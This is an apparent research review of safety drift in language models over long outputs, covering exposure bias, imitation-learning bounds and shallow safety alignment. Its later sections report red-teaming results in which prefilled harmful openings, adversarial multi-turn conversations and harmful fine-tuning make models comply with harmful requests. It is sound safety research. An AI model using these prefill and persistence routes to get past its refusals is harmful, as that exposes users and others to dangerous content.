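# Does a language model's own text weaken its safety over long outputs?

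## How a model builds on its own text, and what counts as safety drift

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model reads all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Schmidt (2019) describes this loop in *Generalization in Generation* and explains that such systems are usually called autoregressive models because their new predictions depend on their old ones. Over a long answer, the model may run several thousand times, and on every run after the first it reads some of its own writing.

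This matters for safety because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and keep to certain values, and that training seems to become less effective as the text gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a person first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. One proposed explanation is that each slip in the model's own earlier text makes the next one more likely.

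### From request to reply

Write x for the request and y for a reply of T tokens. The probability that the model produces that exact reply follows from the chain rule of probability:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

or, for short, the product over t of p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}). Every factor after the first has the model's own earlier tokens to the right of the bar. A bad token therefore stays in the condition for everything that follows, unless some other program removes it. The formula does not make decline inevitable, though. As Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out, the chain rule holds for any distribution over sequences, so a good enough next-token predictor could in principle reproduce text that never goes wrong. Whether real models drift depends on what training has taught them to do after flawed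 text.

A chat is also a single sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which makes a widely used library of model software, explains how a program combines the messages into this sequence, usually with special markers that show who sent each one. The common roles are the system (general instructions for the model, normally at the start), the user, and the assistant, which is the model. In many formats a marker opens the assistant's turn, and without it a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The markers separate the model's words from the user's, but the model uses both to predict the next token.

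In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, which include refusals of harmful requests. Both stages normally use teacher forcing, in which the model is trained to predict each token from the correct reference text before it, never from tokens it has produced itself. Schmidt notes that this method follows from the chain rule when the goal is to make the training text as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable.

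Someone other than the model can also write the start of its reply, which is called a prefill. The model then continues as if the words were its own. Prefills have ordinary uses. An example from Hugging Face opens a reply in a data format so that the model continues in that format, and one in Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* picks the colour green and leaves the model to supply the reason. Safety researchers use prefills to measure what a model does once a reply has begun badly. Anthropic stopped supporting prefills on its newer models, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

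### Four kinds of long output

"Long output" covers four situations, and they differ in who else adds text along the way.

While a model writes a single long answer, it receives no new outside input. One reply from Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, can run to 128,000 tokens, according to the Anthropic notes. If safety falls partway through such an answer, further prompting from the user cannot be the cause.

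The long chain of reasoning that many models write before their final answer also consists of their own text, unless they stop to call a tool. According to an Anthropic support article, programs using the company's models send earlier reasoning back with each new exchange, so a faulty line of thought can still be in the record several turns later.

In a long conversation, the user adds a message between the model's replies. The user may repeat a request, reword it or build on something the model has conceded. The conversation then contains text from both the user and the model, and each has influenced what the other wrote.

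In a long agent run, the model works through a task by taking actions, and tools add text such as web pages, files, program output and error messages. A user may also step in. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes runs that can last hours, days or even weeks. Runs this long often exceed what a model can read at once, and some systems replace the older text with a summary, which may omit a lapse or only mention it.

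### What a falling safety score leaves open

A lapse is a stretch of output in which the model departs from how it was trained or told to behave. It can be a whole reply or part of one. OpenAI trains its recent models to give partial or high-level answers to some risky requests, so a reply can contain acceptable paragraphs and one with information the model should have withheld. The lapse rate is the probability that the next stretch is a lapse, given the text so far.

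Safety drift is a decline in how often a model refuses harmful requests, or in how well it follows instructed values, as an output or conversation gets longer. Some writers include a cause in the definition. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) applies the term to agents that at first refuse dangerous instructions and later comply because newly generated text has diluted the original constraints. That may be the cause, but including it in the definition doesn't show that it is, and the term is more useful if it refers only to the decline.

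A fall in safety with length is easy to misread, because longer outputs give a model more chances to lapse. If a model has a 0.5% chance of lapsing in each block of 100 tokens, regardless of what it has already written, its chance of getting through 50 blocks without a lapse is 0.995^50, or about 78%. So 22% of its 5,000-token outputs would contain at least one lapse, compared with 0.5% of its 100-token outputs and more than 99% of its outputs at the full 128,000 tokens. An evaluator who marks each output safe or unsafe as a whole will see a steep decline with length, even though the model's lapse rate is the same in every block.

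Bachmann and Nagarajan do the equivalent calculation for accuracy and find that an error rate of 1% per token gives an 86% chance of at least one error within 200 tokens. Their formula assumes that the rate holds after correct text, so it doesn't show what happens after an error. Any score that only records whether an output contains a lapse has the same limitation.

Suppose a second model also starts at 0.5%, but its rate jumps to 20% after its first lapse and stays there. It also has a 22% chance of at least one lapse in 50 blocks, because the two models behave identically until the first lapse. But outputs with any lapse average about 1.1 lapses in the first model and about 6 in the second. Only the second model is self-conditioning, which means that its earlier lapses make later ones more likely.

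Counting lapses block by block is therefore a better measurement, but it does not establish their cause, as two further invented cases show. In one, one request in forty produces lapses at a constant rate of 20% per block, and the other thirty-nine produce none. In the other, the lapse rate depends only on length and rises exactly as the average rate does in the self-conditioning model.

| Invented model | Outputs with a lapse in 50 blocks | Average lapse rate at block 50 | Lapse rate just after a lapse |
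|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 22% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Jump to 20% after first lapse | 22% | 4.7% | 20% |
| One request in forty is hard | 2.5% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Rate climbs with length only | 75% | 4.7% | at most 4.7% |

The hard requests produce clusters of lapses even when the model's own text has no effect. Length alone produces the same rising average as self-conditioning. Hard requests that get harder with length could therefore match self-conditioning in every column. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to change the model's earlier text and keep everything else the same.

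The same confusion has arisen in research on AI agents, which measures success at tasks rather than safety. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that one set of results on software and research tasks was fitted well by a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and the risk in the next minute does not depend on how much of the task the agent has already done. Ord cautioned in a footnote that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the failure rate for the whole collection will appear to fall with length even if it is constant within every task, because agents tend to fail the hard tasks early and the remaining tasks are easier.

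Later fits did show such a fall, and Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curves cannot support this. Zhao proves that a success curve of the usual shape, if shallow enough, is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays level or rises within each task. Running the same task several times helps by showing how much tasks differ, but inferring change within a task still requires assuming that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length. That assumption failed in four experiments on two open models. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, accuracy fell on the opening steps that both versions shared. Evaluators make the same assumption about safety when they compare short answers with long ones and treat the short ones as the beginnings of the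 long ones.

Real safety data can overcome the first of these difficulties. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a persistent user with a harmful aim, and a separate classifier judged every reply on its own. Across three open-weight models and two harmful requests, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. The figure was 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the fifty-first. Compounding cannot produce this decline because each reply counts once, so the lapse rate itself rose.

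Why it rose is less clear. Salmani and Lewis suggest two possible causes, a less reliable assistant and a more effective adversary. They report that the user's messages became safer over stretches where the assistant's replies became worse, which they take as a sign that the conversation history matters. But they warn that the user may still be pursuing the harmful aim indirectly in messages the classifier passes as safe. The history also includes the user's earlier messages, not just the model's concessions. The result is therefore only weak evidence of self-conditioning. It is good evidence of safety drift under pressure, though from a small set of requests and a single classifier.

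Other causes are plausible in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with requests that look harmless alone but mean something else after earlier signs of distress. A model that answers such a request may be as cautious as it was at the start, but have failed to become more cautious when the user's messages called for it. A model can also forget an instruction without any earlier lapse. In agent runs, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long stretches, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

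### The question and four answers

One question is whether the lapse rate rises as the output grows, with the request held fixed. Another is whether the model's own text causes the rise. Answering the second requires comparing two records of equal length, with the same user and tool messages, that differ only in whether the model's earlier text contains lapses. If the model is more likely to lapse after the record that contains lapses, it is self-conditioning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguished self-conditioning from the effect of longer text alone, but it studied accuracy on a simple running-sum task. A model that repeats its arithmetic mistakes does not necessarily repeat its safety lapses.

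There are four competing explanations of safety drift, and more than one could be true of the same model. On the exposure-bias view, teacher forcing showed the model only correct text, so a lapse of its own puts it in a situation that training never covered, and it is likely to lapse again. On the shallow safety alignment view, safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so once the model has begun a reply without refusing, there is little to keep it from producing unsafe text. On a third view, the text so far is evidence about what kind of speaker is producing it, so after a lapse the model is more likely to continue as a speaker who lapses. On the fourth view, the model's own text plays a minor part, and most of the drift comes from persistent users and the length of the text the model has to read.

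## The view that models were never trained on their own mistakes

On the exposure-bias view, safety drifts because training with teacher forcing never covered what to do after a mistake, so one mistake tends to lead to another. Almost all the theory and evidence behind this view concerns accuracy or prose quality. Its extension to safety is an argument that none of the work described here tested.

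### Where the idea came from

In 2015, many text generators were recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a running summary forward. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) warned that an early mistake can grow quickly because it may put the model in a state that it did not encounter in training. The paper proposed scheduled sampling, which mixes some of the model's own predictions into the training text.

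Later that year, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named the problem exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real data and never to its own predictions. Both teams' remedies raised scores on tasks such as captioning, but that is indirect evidence about the cause. Bengio and colleagues said it was unclear whether scheduled sampling had helped on one of their tasks, parsing sentences, by reducing the mismatch between training and generation or by reducing overfitting.

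### What one mistake can cost

The mathematical case comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert, such as a person steering a car in a racing game. The program learns from the situations the expert encountered and what the expert did in each. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's losses relative to the expert can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result in terms of mistakes: a learner that errs with probability e in situations the expert encountered can make as many as T²e mistakes over T steps.

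A simple version of the reasoning assumes that e is the same at every step and that each mistake costs one point. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert, so its chance of making that first mistake at any given step is at most e. Afterwards it may be somewhere the expert never went. The training data contain no examples from there, so in the worst case the learner gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 points. Multiplying each cost by e and adding up the steps gives

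e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1)/2

which is never more than T²e.

With e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, T²e is 1,000, which would mean a mistake at every step. The bound is loose at this length because it is calculated as if a late mistake could always be the first, even though an earlier one may already have happened. A learner that never recovered would average about 368 mistakes. If mistakes had no aftereffects, the average would be Te, or one. The quadratic growth is easier to see in shorter tasks, where the learner that never recovers averages 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200.

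Recovery can bring the total cost back down to the order of Te. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the total grows only in proportion to T. But in this bound, e must be the error rate in the states the learner reaches. So the task must allow recovery, and the learner must also act well after its own mistakes, which it gets no practice at by copying a flawless expert. DAgger, the training method Ross and colleagues introduced, provides that practice by having the expert supply the right action for states the learner has reached.

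| What happens after a mistake | Average mistakes in 1,000 steps, e = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| The learner is as reliable as before | 1 |
| It has a 20% chance of recovering at each step | 5 |
| Only another slip puts it right | 284 |
| It never recovers | 368 |

The figure of 284 comes from a formula that Ross and colleagues report for a known problem in sequence prediction. The formula applies to a learner that chooses between two outputs and, once wrong, stays wrong until it makes another mistake. The other rows are invented cases. Testing only in the expert's states would not distinguish the four learners.

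### Error growth in a language model

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) applied this analysis to text. Treating the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, they showed that teacher forcing is a form of copying an expert. To measure accumulated error, they needed an expert that could assign probabilities to the next token after any text, including a model's own bad text. As a stand-in, they used a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with extra training on Wikipedia articles. The learner, a small GPT-2 without that training, continued 20,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens.

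Arora and colleagues measured how far the learner's probabilities were from the stand-in's at each step, using the average logarithm of the ratio between them. They did this on reference text and on text the learner had written. If errors did not accumulate, the total error on the learner's own text would equal the average error per step on reference text multiplied by the length. The total grew faster than that, along a curve they describe as near-quadratic.

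The size of the excess depended on how the software picked each token. Drawing at random from the model's probabilities produced 39% more error than if errors had not accumulated, and a setting that made the draws more random reduced this to 25%. Always taking the most probable token produced an excess of 61% by one reported figure and over 70% by another. It also made the model repeat itself, in one example writing the same sentence about a naval blockade again and again.

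Perplexity, a standard measure of language models, captured little of this. It measures how well a model predicts the next token of human text, so the preceding text is always correct. In Arora and colleagues' data, the logarithm of perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the error per step on reference text, but at only 0.4003 with the error per step along the model's own text. Similarly, a safety test that consists of fresh harmful requests measures how often a model lapses from a clean start, but gives little information about what happens after a lapse.

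The growth has the shape the theory predicts, but it is modest. An excess of 70% means the total error is 1.7 times what it would be without accumulation, whereas the theoretical worst case at 512 tokens is 512 times. The stand-in expert is also a doubtful standard, because it too learned from human text and may assign poor probabilities after a garbled passage. The experiment is good evidence that errors accumulated in the prose of a small, old model, but it did not test safety.

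### From bad prose to unsafe answers

In the safety version of the argument, the expert is whoever writes a model's example conversations. In a typical example, the assistant refuses a harmful request immediately, and any earlier replies it gave are acceptable too. Training on such examples makes refusal more probable when the earlier replies are acceptable. The examples do not show the assistant stopping partway through a harmful answer. So if the model begins one, because of an unlucky draw of tokens or an unusual request, none of its safety examples directly covers what it should write next.

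On this account, e is the rate at which a model lapses when its earlier text contains no lapses, and developers can reduce it with more examples of refusals. A model could refuse 999 of 1,000 harmful requests and still be very unlikely to stop once it had started to answer the other one. That single failure would produce more unsafe text the longer the answer continued.

However, the T² bound is only an upper limit on losses, not a prediction of them. A model in an unfamiliar state might continue the harmful answer, but it might also break off or write nonsense. To explain safety drift, the exposure-bias view therefore needs a further premise about why the model would continue the harmful answer. The most plausible one is that pretraining has taught it to continue whatever a text has begun.

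Reinforcement learning also complicates this view, because it trains the model on replies the model wrote itself. Ranzato and colleagues proposed a form of it in 2015 for that reason. Models that have had a lot of this training should therefore suffer less from exposure bias, though they may still have some. If a model rarely writes unsafe text during training, few of its training replies contain any to recover from. And if every reply containing unsafe text gets the lowest score, the model isn't rewarded for stopping partway through one.

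### Ordinary generalisation and self-recovery

Schmidt argues that exposure bias is a failure to generalise. Almost any long passage is new to a model, whoever wrote it, and a model with enough capacity could in principle learn the true distribution of text by teacher forcing alone. On this view, the model's own output is another kind of unfamiliar text, and the remedy would be whatever helps a model generalise.

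The two explanations are hard to separate in practice. In *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had small recurrent models complete sentences from the news. The completions got worse as the supplied opening got longer, and worse still when the opening came from outside the training data. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign of exposure bias. But people had written all the openings, and in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) objected that such a comparison instead measures the gap between familiar and unfamiliar text.

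Schmidt's argument changes the explanation of the failure more than it changes how dangerous the failure is. A model that generalises badly to text containing a lapse may well lapse again, whatever the failure is called. But the argument undermines the claim that models have no experience of recovering. Pretraining text includes people correcting themselves, apologising and changing their minds, and a model may have learned from them how to abandon a bad answer.

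Tianxing He and colleagues measured the effect of a model's own text more directly. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by another 20 to 60 tokens from either the real article or the model. Then they scored the model's next 20 tokens. If exposure bias were serious, these continuations should have been much better after real text. Automatic quality scores were only about 1% higher or less after real text, and the gap did not clearly grow with length. Human raters scored quality from 0 to 5, and their average was 3.61 after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's own.

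Shuffling the words in the real passages had a larger effect. He and colleagues found that a standard quality score was 6% to 10% better after the intact passages than after the shuffled ones, but this difference shrank as the model wrote more of its own text. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it may prevent errors from building up.

This seems to conflict with the near-quadratic growth that Arora and colleagues found, but the teams used different measures over different lengths. He and colleagues relied mainly on overlap with real articles and on human ratings, after passages of up to about 100 tokens. Arora and colleagues compared probabilities over as many as 512 tokens. An effect that builds slowly could be detectable only in the longer passages. The result from He and colleagues is still strong evidence against the idea that a model's prose gets much worse soon after the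 human-written text ends.

A model's ability to recover from shuffled words in an encyclopedia article is much weaker evidence about safety. The model recovers by returning to fluent text on the same topic. A half-written harmful answer is already fluent and on topic, so the same tendency could help the model finish it.

### When length stops mattering

A bolder claim is that accumulating errors inevitably ruin long outputs. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun (2023) among those who have speculated that this is a fundamental limitation. The simplest form of the argument is the same compounding calculation that Bachmann and Nagarajan made for accuracy. If every token has an independent chance of being wrong and errors are never corrected, the chance of an entirely correct output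 shrinks towards zero as the output grows.

Neither assumption is reliable. A wrong token early in a piece of reasoning may not ruin the result if the model later corrects it. Assuming that errors are independent also makes this a poor argument for exposure bias, because earlier errors would then not make later ones more likely, and the lapse rate would stay constant however long the output is.

More recent theory gives conditions under which the penalty for length disappears. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) revisits the quadratic result for learners that copy an expert. The older theorem holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, whereas the 2024 paper holds the number of complete example sequences fixed. Longer examples contain more steps to learn from, so if the model uses the same parameters at every step, its error per step can fall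 as the length grows.

Their result depends on the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token. These losses add up to the loss for the whole sequence, so training on single tokens also fits the distribution of complete sequences. Suppose there are N candidate models, one of which matches the expert exactly, and training uses n independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and true distributions is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n. The Hellinger distance is zero when two distributions are identical. The length of the sequence does not appear in the bound.

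The same distance limits how much the model and the people who wrote its training examples can differ in average score, for any score between 0 and 1 given to complete replies. For safety, a reply can score 1 if it contains no lapse and 0 if it contains any. A model with enough safe examples would then be almost as safe as the people who wrote them, even over long replies and without ever training on a lapse, because it would hardly ever make a first one. The guarantee doesn't cover what the model does after a lapse. It also applies only to requests and replies like those in training, so it doesn't cover a conversation lasting hours if the model learned from short refusals.

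Even within those limits, error can still grow with length. Foster and colleagues identify exceptions when the expert chooses at random and every step carries a reward, and when the model cannot represent the expert. In their test on a language of matched brackets, error rose with length.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that when no available model matches the expert, teacher forcing can select a model whose squared distance from the expert grows in proportion to sequence length, even if a much closer model is available. For example, if the closest model has a squared distance of 0.001, the selected one can have a squared distance of around 1 over 1,000 tokens, which is a severe mismatch. They prove that any training objective that adds up losses token by token can incur a penalty proportional to length in the worst case. Another statistical method avoids this penalty in principle but takes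 too much computation to be practical.

In theory, then, the exposure-bias view can still hold, but only under certain conditions. Rohatgi and colleagues mention several sources of mismatch, including limited capacity, a weaker model that learns from a stronger one, and an expert with information that the learner lacks. Safety examples could easily lack such information, for instance if a writer refuses a request because of a policy that does not appear in the conversation. Experiments would have to show whether these mismatches are large enough to matter in current models.

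### What the view predicts

If exposure bias causes safety drift, a model's lapse rate should rise after a lapse and fall when an experimenter replaces that lapse with acceptable text of the same length. A lapse late in a reply should do about as much damage as an early one if training covered neither. The damage should depend on how unfamiliar the text is, so even harmless oddities such as garbled sentences might weaken refusals somewhat. Small models trained to copy larger ones should be especially prone to drift.

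If this view is right, training on more examples of refusals after clean histories should make the first lapse rarer but do little to prevent a second from following. Training on examples that begin partway through a bad answer and then return to safe behaviour should raise the recovery rate. So should reinforcement learning, if the model's training replies contain lapses and the model is rewarded for stopping. If a model had practised recovering from its own lapses extensively and still became just as likely to lapse again after each one, exposure bias would be a poor explanation.

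## The view that safety training only reaches the opening words

On the shallow safety alignment view, if the first few words of a reply don't contain a refusal, the rest continues much as it would have before safety training. The evidence for this view comes from tests with harmful requests, unlike the evidence for exposure bias, which comes from arithmetic or prose. But in nearly all the tests with harmful requests, researchers supplied the start of the unsafe reply themselves.

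### Where safety training changes a model

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed this view in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* after studying two pairs of models, one from the Llama 2 family and one from the Gemma family. Each pair had a base model, which had only been pretrained, and an aligned model, which its developers had fine-tuned to chat and to refuse harmful requests.

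In reply to 330 harmful requests, the aligned Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then had the base models continue from refusal openings like these. Without an opening, the base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the base Gemma to 85.4%. The most effective opening reduced these rates to 2.1% and 1.0%, and the others reduced them to between 2.7% and 16.4%. The base models had learned in pretraining that text that starts by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it. Safety training could therefore do well on ordinary tests by changing only the first few words of a reply.

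To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the two models' next-token probabilities at each position in a reply, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

Here P(v) is the probability that the aligned model gives to token v, Q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal token 99% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is 2.2 (using natural logarithms). If the aligned model gives it 30% and the base model gives it 25%, the divergence is 0.006.

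Both models received the same harmful requests and the same harmful answers. The answers came from a version of GPT-3.5 without its safeguards. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5.

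KL divergence counts every difference between the models, though, and chat training changes style as well as safety. When Bach and colleagues looked for tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned one, they found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Attempts to undo safety training give more direct evidence that the opening matters. In one test by Qi and colleagues, further training on harmful examples raised the aligned Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the training but held the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, the rate reached only 4.6%.

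### Why later tokens might teach the model so little

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training a model on an example refusal pushes it to make each token in the refusal more probable. With the usual training loss, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so the push is 0.9 for a token at 10% and 0.01 for a token at 99%. If a base model can already complete a refusal once it has begun, the later tokens already have high probability, and the model learns mainly from the opening ones.

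Lyu and colleagues call the underlying property autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a collection of texts if, for every text x and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that

p(x_{t+1} | x₁, …, x_t) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

In other words, after reading enough of the text, the model is almost certain of every token that follows. The condition is only informative if t_c comes early, since any finite text satisfies it trivially when t_c is the last token. Lyu and colleagues assume that the condition holds for both refusals and harmful answers, once the first few tokens are in place. Their argument then has four steps:

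1. A model gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the scores form a matrix. If the model gives one token a probability above 1 − ε, the squares of the matrix's entries add up to less than 2ε.
2. The scores depend on the model's parameters. If C limits how quickly the scores can change as the parameters change, the probabilities can change at a rate of at most C√(2ε).
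3. The training gradient, which determines how each update changes the parameters, is built from one term per token. After t_c, each term is smaller than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). This holds for supervised fine-tuning on example replies. It also holds, up to a constant factor, for direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred reply more probable relative to a rejected one.
4. A small update therefore barely changes the late probabilities, so the model is still nearly certain of the late tokens at the next update, and the same reasoning applies again.

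The resulting theorem states that after a fixed number of updates, the model's probabilities for late tokens stay within a chosen distance of the base model's. It requires the updates to be small enough in total and assumes that training succeeds on the opening tokens.

The weak point is the assumption of near-certainty. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that two base Llama models gave to each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions, as they expected, but then levelled off at around 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the limit in the first step is 1, but the squares in that matrix never add up to more than 0.25, whatever the probabilities, so the theorem rules nothing out. The simpler calculation has the same problem, because a token at 50% still gets a push of 0.5. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long,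 and hundreds of pushes at half strength could easily outweigh a few at full strength.

Lyu and colleagues respond that 0.5 is a high probability for an exact token in open-ended prose, where many wordings would work, and say the measurement supports a "soft" version of their assumption. This is a reasonable defence of the idea, because the model may be unsure how to phrase the rest of a refusal but quite sure that it will be a refusal, in which case the later tokens mainly teach it phrasing. But the theorem is about exact tokens, so it doesn't establish this.

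It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues point out that the replies a model produces during this training rarely have harmful openings, so there is little to penalise. Young (2026) argues in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that even if such replies did occur, the later tokens might get no useful signal.

Young considers the expected harm score of a finished reply, given its first t tokens. A token affects training only to the extent that a different choice would change this expected score. If the first k tokens settle the score, the gradient from harm is zero at every later position. Young calls k the harm horizon. If the opening only partly settles the score, the gradient at each later token is limited by how much that token typically changes the expected score.

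How far Young's argument applies depends on how developers score replies. If a reply that stops halfway through a harmful answer scores better than one that finishes it, the tokens at which the model could stop affect the score. Similarly, the opening words of a partial answer to a risky request don't determine whether the answer is safe. The argument therefore applies best to training in which the main choice is between refusing outright and complying.

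There are other explanations. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trace part of the problem to the training data, where preferred and rejected replies differ mostly in their early tokens. Bach and colleagues argue that gradients weaken with position in all autoregressive training, partly because early tokens influence every later prediction. Their argument seems too general, since pretraining uses the same kind of loss and still teaches models to write well deep into a document.

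### What happens after an unsafe opening

A small divergence at later positions does not prove that a model cannot recover. Suppose that, partway through a harmful answer, an aligned model has a 1% chance of breaking off at each token and the base model has a 0.01% chance. If their predictions otherwise match, the divergence is only about 0.04 per token. Yet over 100 tokens the aligned model would break off 63% of the time and the base model 1%. Researchers therefore need to observe what models write to find out whether they recover.

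Qi and colleagues did this by placing the beginnings of harmful answers in the aligned Llama's replies and having GPT-4 judge the results. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used much longer passages of unsafe text, up to 2,500 tokens. They tested open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They generated the unsafe text with a GPT model they had deliberately misaligned, then searched each tested model's next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases.

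| Unsafe text already in the reply | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42% harmful | Qi and colleagues |
| 40 tokens | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57% harmful | Qi and colleagues |
| 25 tokens | Open models, including gpt-oss | Under 10% refuse | Zhang and colleagues |
| 100 tokens | Claude Sonnet 4 | Under 25% refuse | Zhang and colleagues |
| 500 tokens | Gemma-2-9b-it | 0% to 1.3% refuse | Zhang and colleagues |
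| Up to 2,500 tokens | Claude Sonnet 4 | Falls towards 0% to 15% refusing | Zhang and colleagues |

Without planted text, the open models refused nearly all of the same requests. In the Llama results, the first five tokens caused most of the increase in harmful answers and the next 35 added only 15 percentage points, as one would expect if safety depended on the opening. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also found that harmful answers became more common as the planted text got longer.

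The two measures in the table are not interchangeable. A search for refusal phrases counts a vague or broken continuation as a failure to refuse, even if it contains nothing dangerous. It also misses a model that stops after 60 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' figures may therefore overstate how much harmful content the models produced, but the counting method alone is unlikely to explain drops this large.

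The models tested are also no longer new, and outside researchers can't repeat the measurement on Anthropic's latest models because those don't accept prefills. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), though, still found in tests with planted openings that standard fine-tuning left safety heavily dependent on early refusal phrases.

A long refusal does not seem to stop a model from continuing unsafe text that follows it. When Lyu and colleagues placed a short stretch of unsafe text at a random point inside a refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it produced no refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens in more than 75% of cases. They also tested a Llama model with extra training on ordinary refusals. After 25 tokens of unsafe text, it failed to refuse 76.6% of the time when the text came inside a refusal and 75.3% when it came at the start of the response. With 100 tokens, the figures were 85.8% and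 84.3%.

These averages include cases in which the refusal had barely begun, and a model that has just refused may not repeat the usual phrases. Even so, the near-equality suggests that the latest stretch of text matters more than its position in the reply, and that the same tendency keeps both refusals and harmful answers going.

The critical point can also come after the start of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding whether to refuse. The model diverged from its untrained version throughout the assessment, most strongly around the token that stated the decision, and then the divergence faded. Overwriting the decision made the rest of the reply safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change.

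For models that reason at length before answering, the evidence is mixed. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that, at the start of the reasoning, the models' internal states already strongly indicated whether they would refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in some poorly aligned models, an internal sign of refusal persisted through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer.

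### How this differs from exposure bias

On both views, one lapse should lead to another, but for different reasons. On the exposure-bias view, the model performs badly after the first lapse because the situation is unfamiliar. On the shallow alignment view, the situation may be familiar, because pretraining text is full of instructions that continue once begun, and safety training never changed the model's ability to continue them. This last point is the further premise that the exposure-bias view needs.

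If safety training affects only the opening words of a response, an unsafe opening should have the same effect on the rest whether the model, a user or a researcher wrote it.

The finding that unsafe text does as much damage inside a refusal as at the start fits both views. A better test would be to put garbled but harmless sentences in earlier replies. These should weaken later refusals if unfamiliar text is the problem, but have little effect if safety training still controls the opening of each new reply.

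Another test is to give a base model and its aligned version the same unsafe text and compare their recovery rates. If alignment is shallow, the rates should be nearly equal. Young's analysis shows that divergence alone would not be enough, because a model uses the same parameters at every position. Training on the opening words can therefore also change later probabilities without making recovery more likely. The late divergence of 0.5 that Bach and colleagues measured could be such a side effect.

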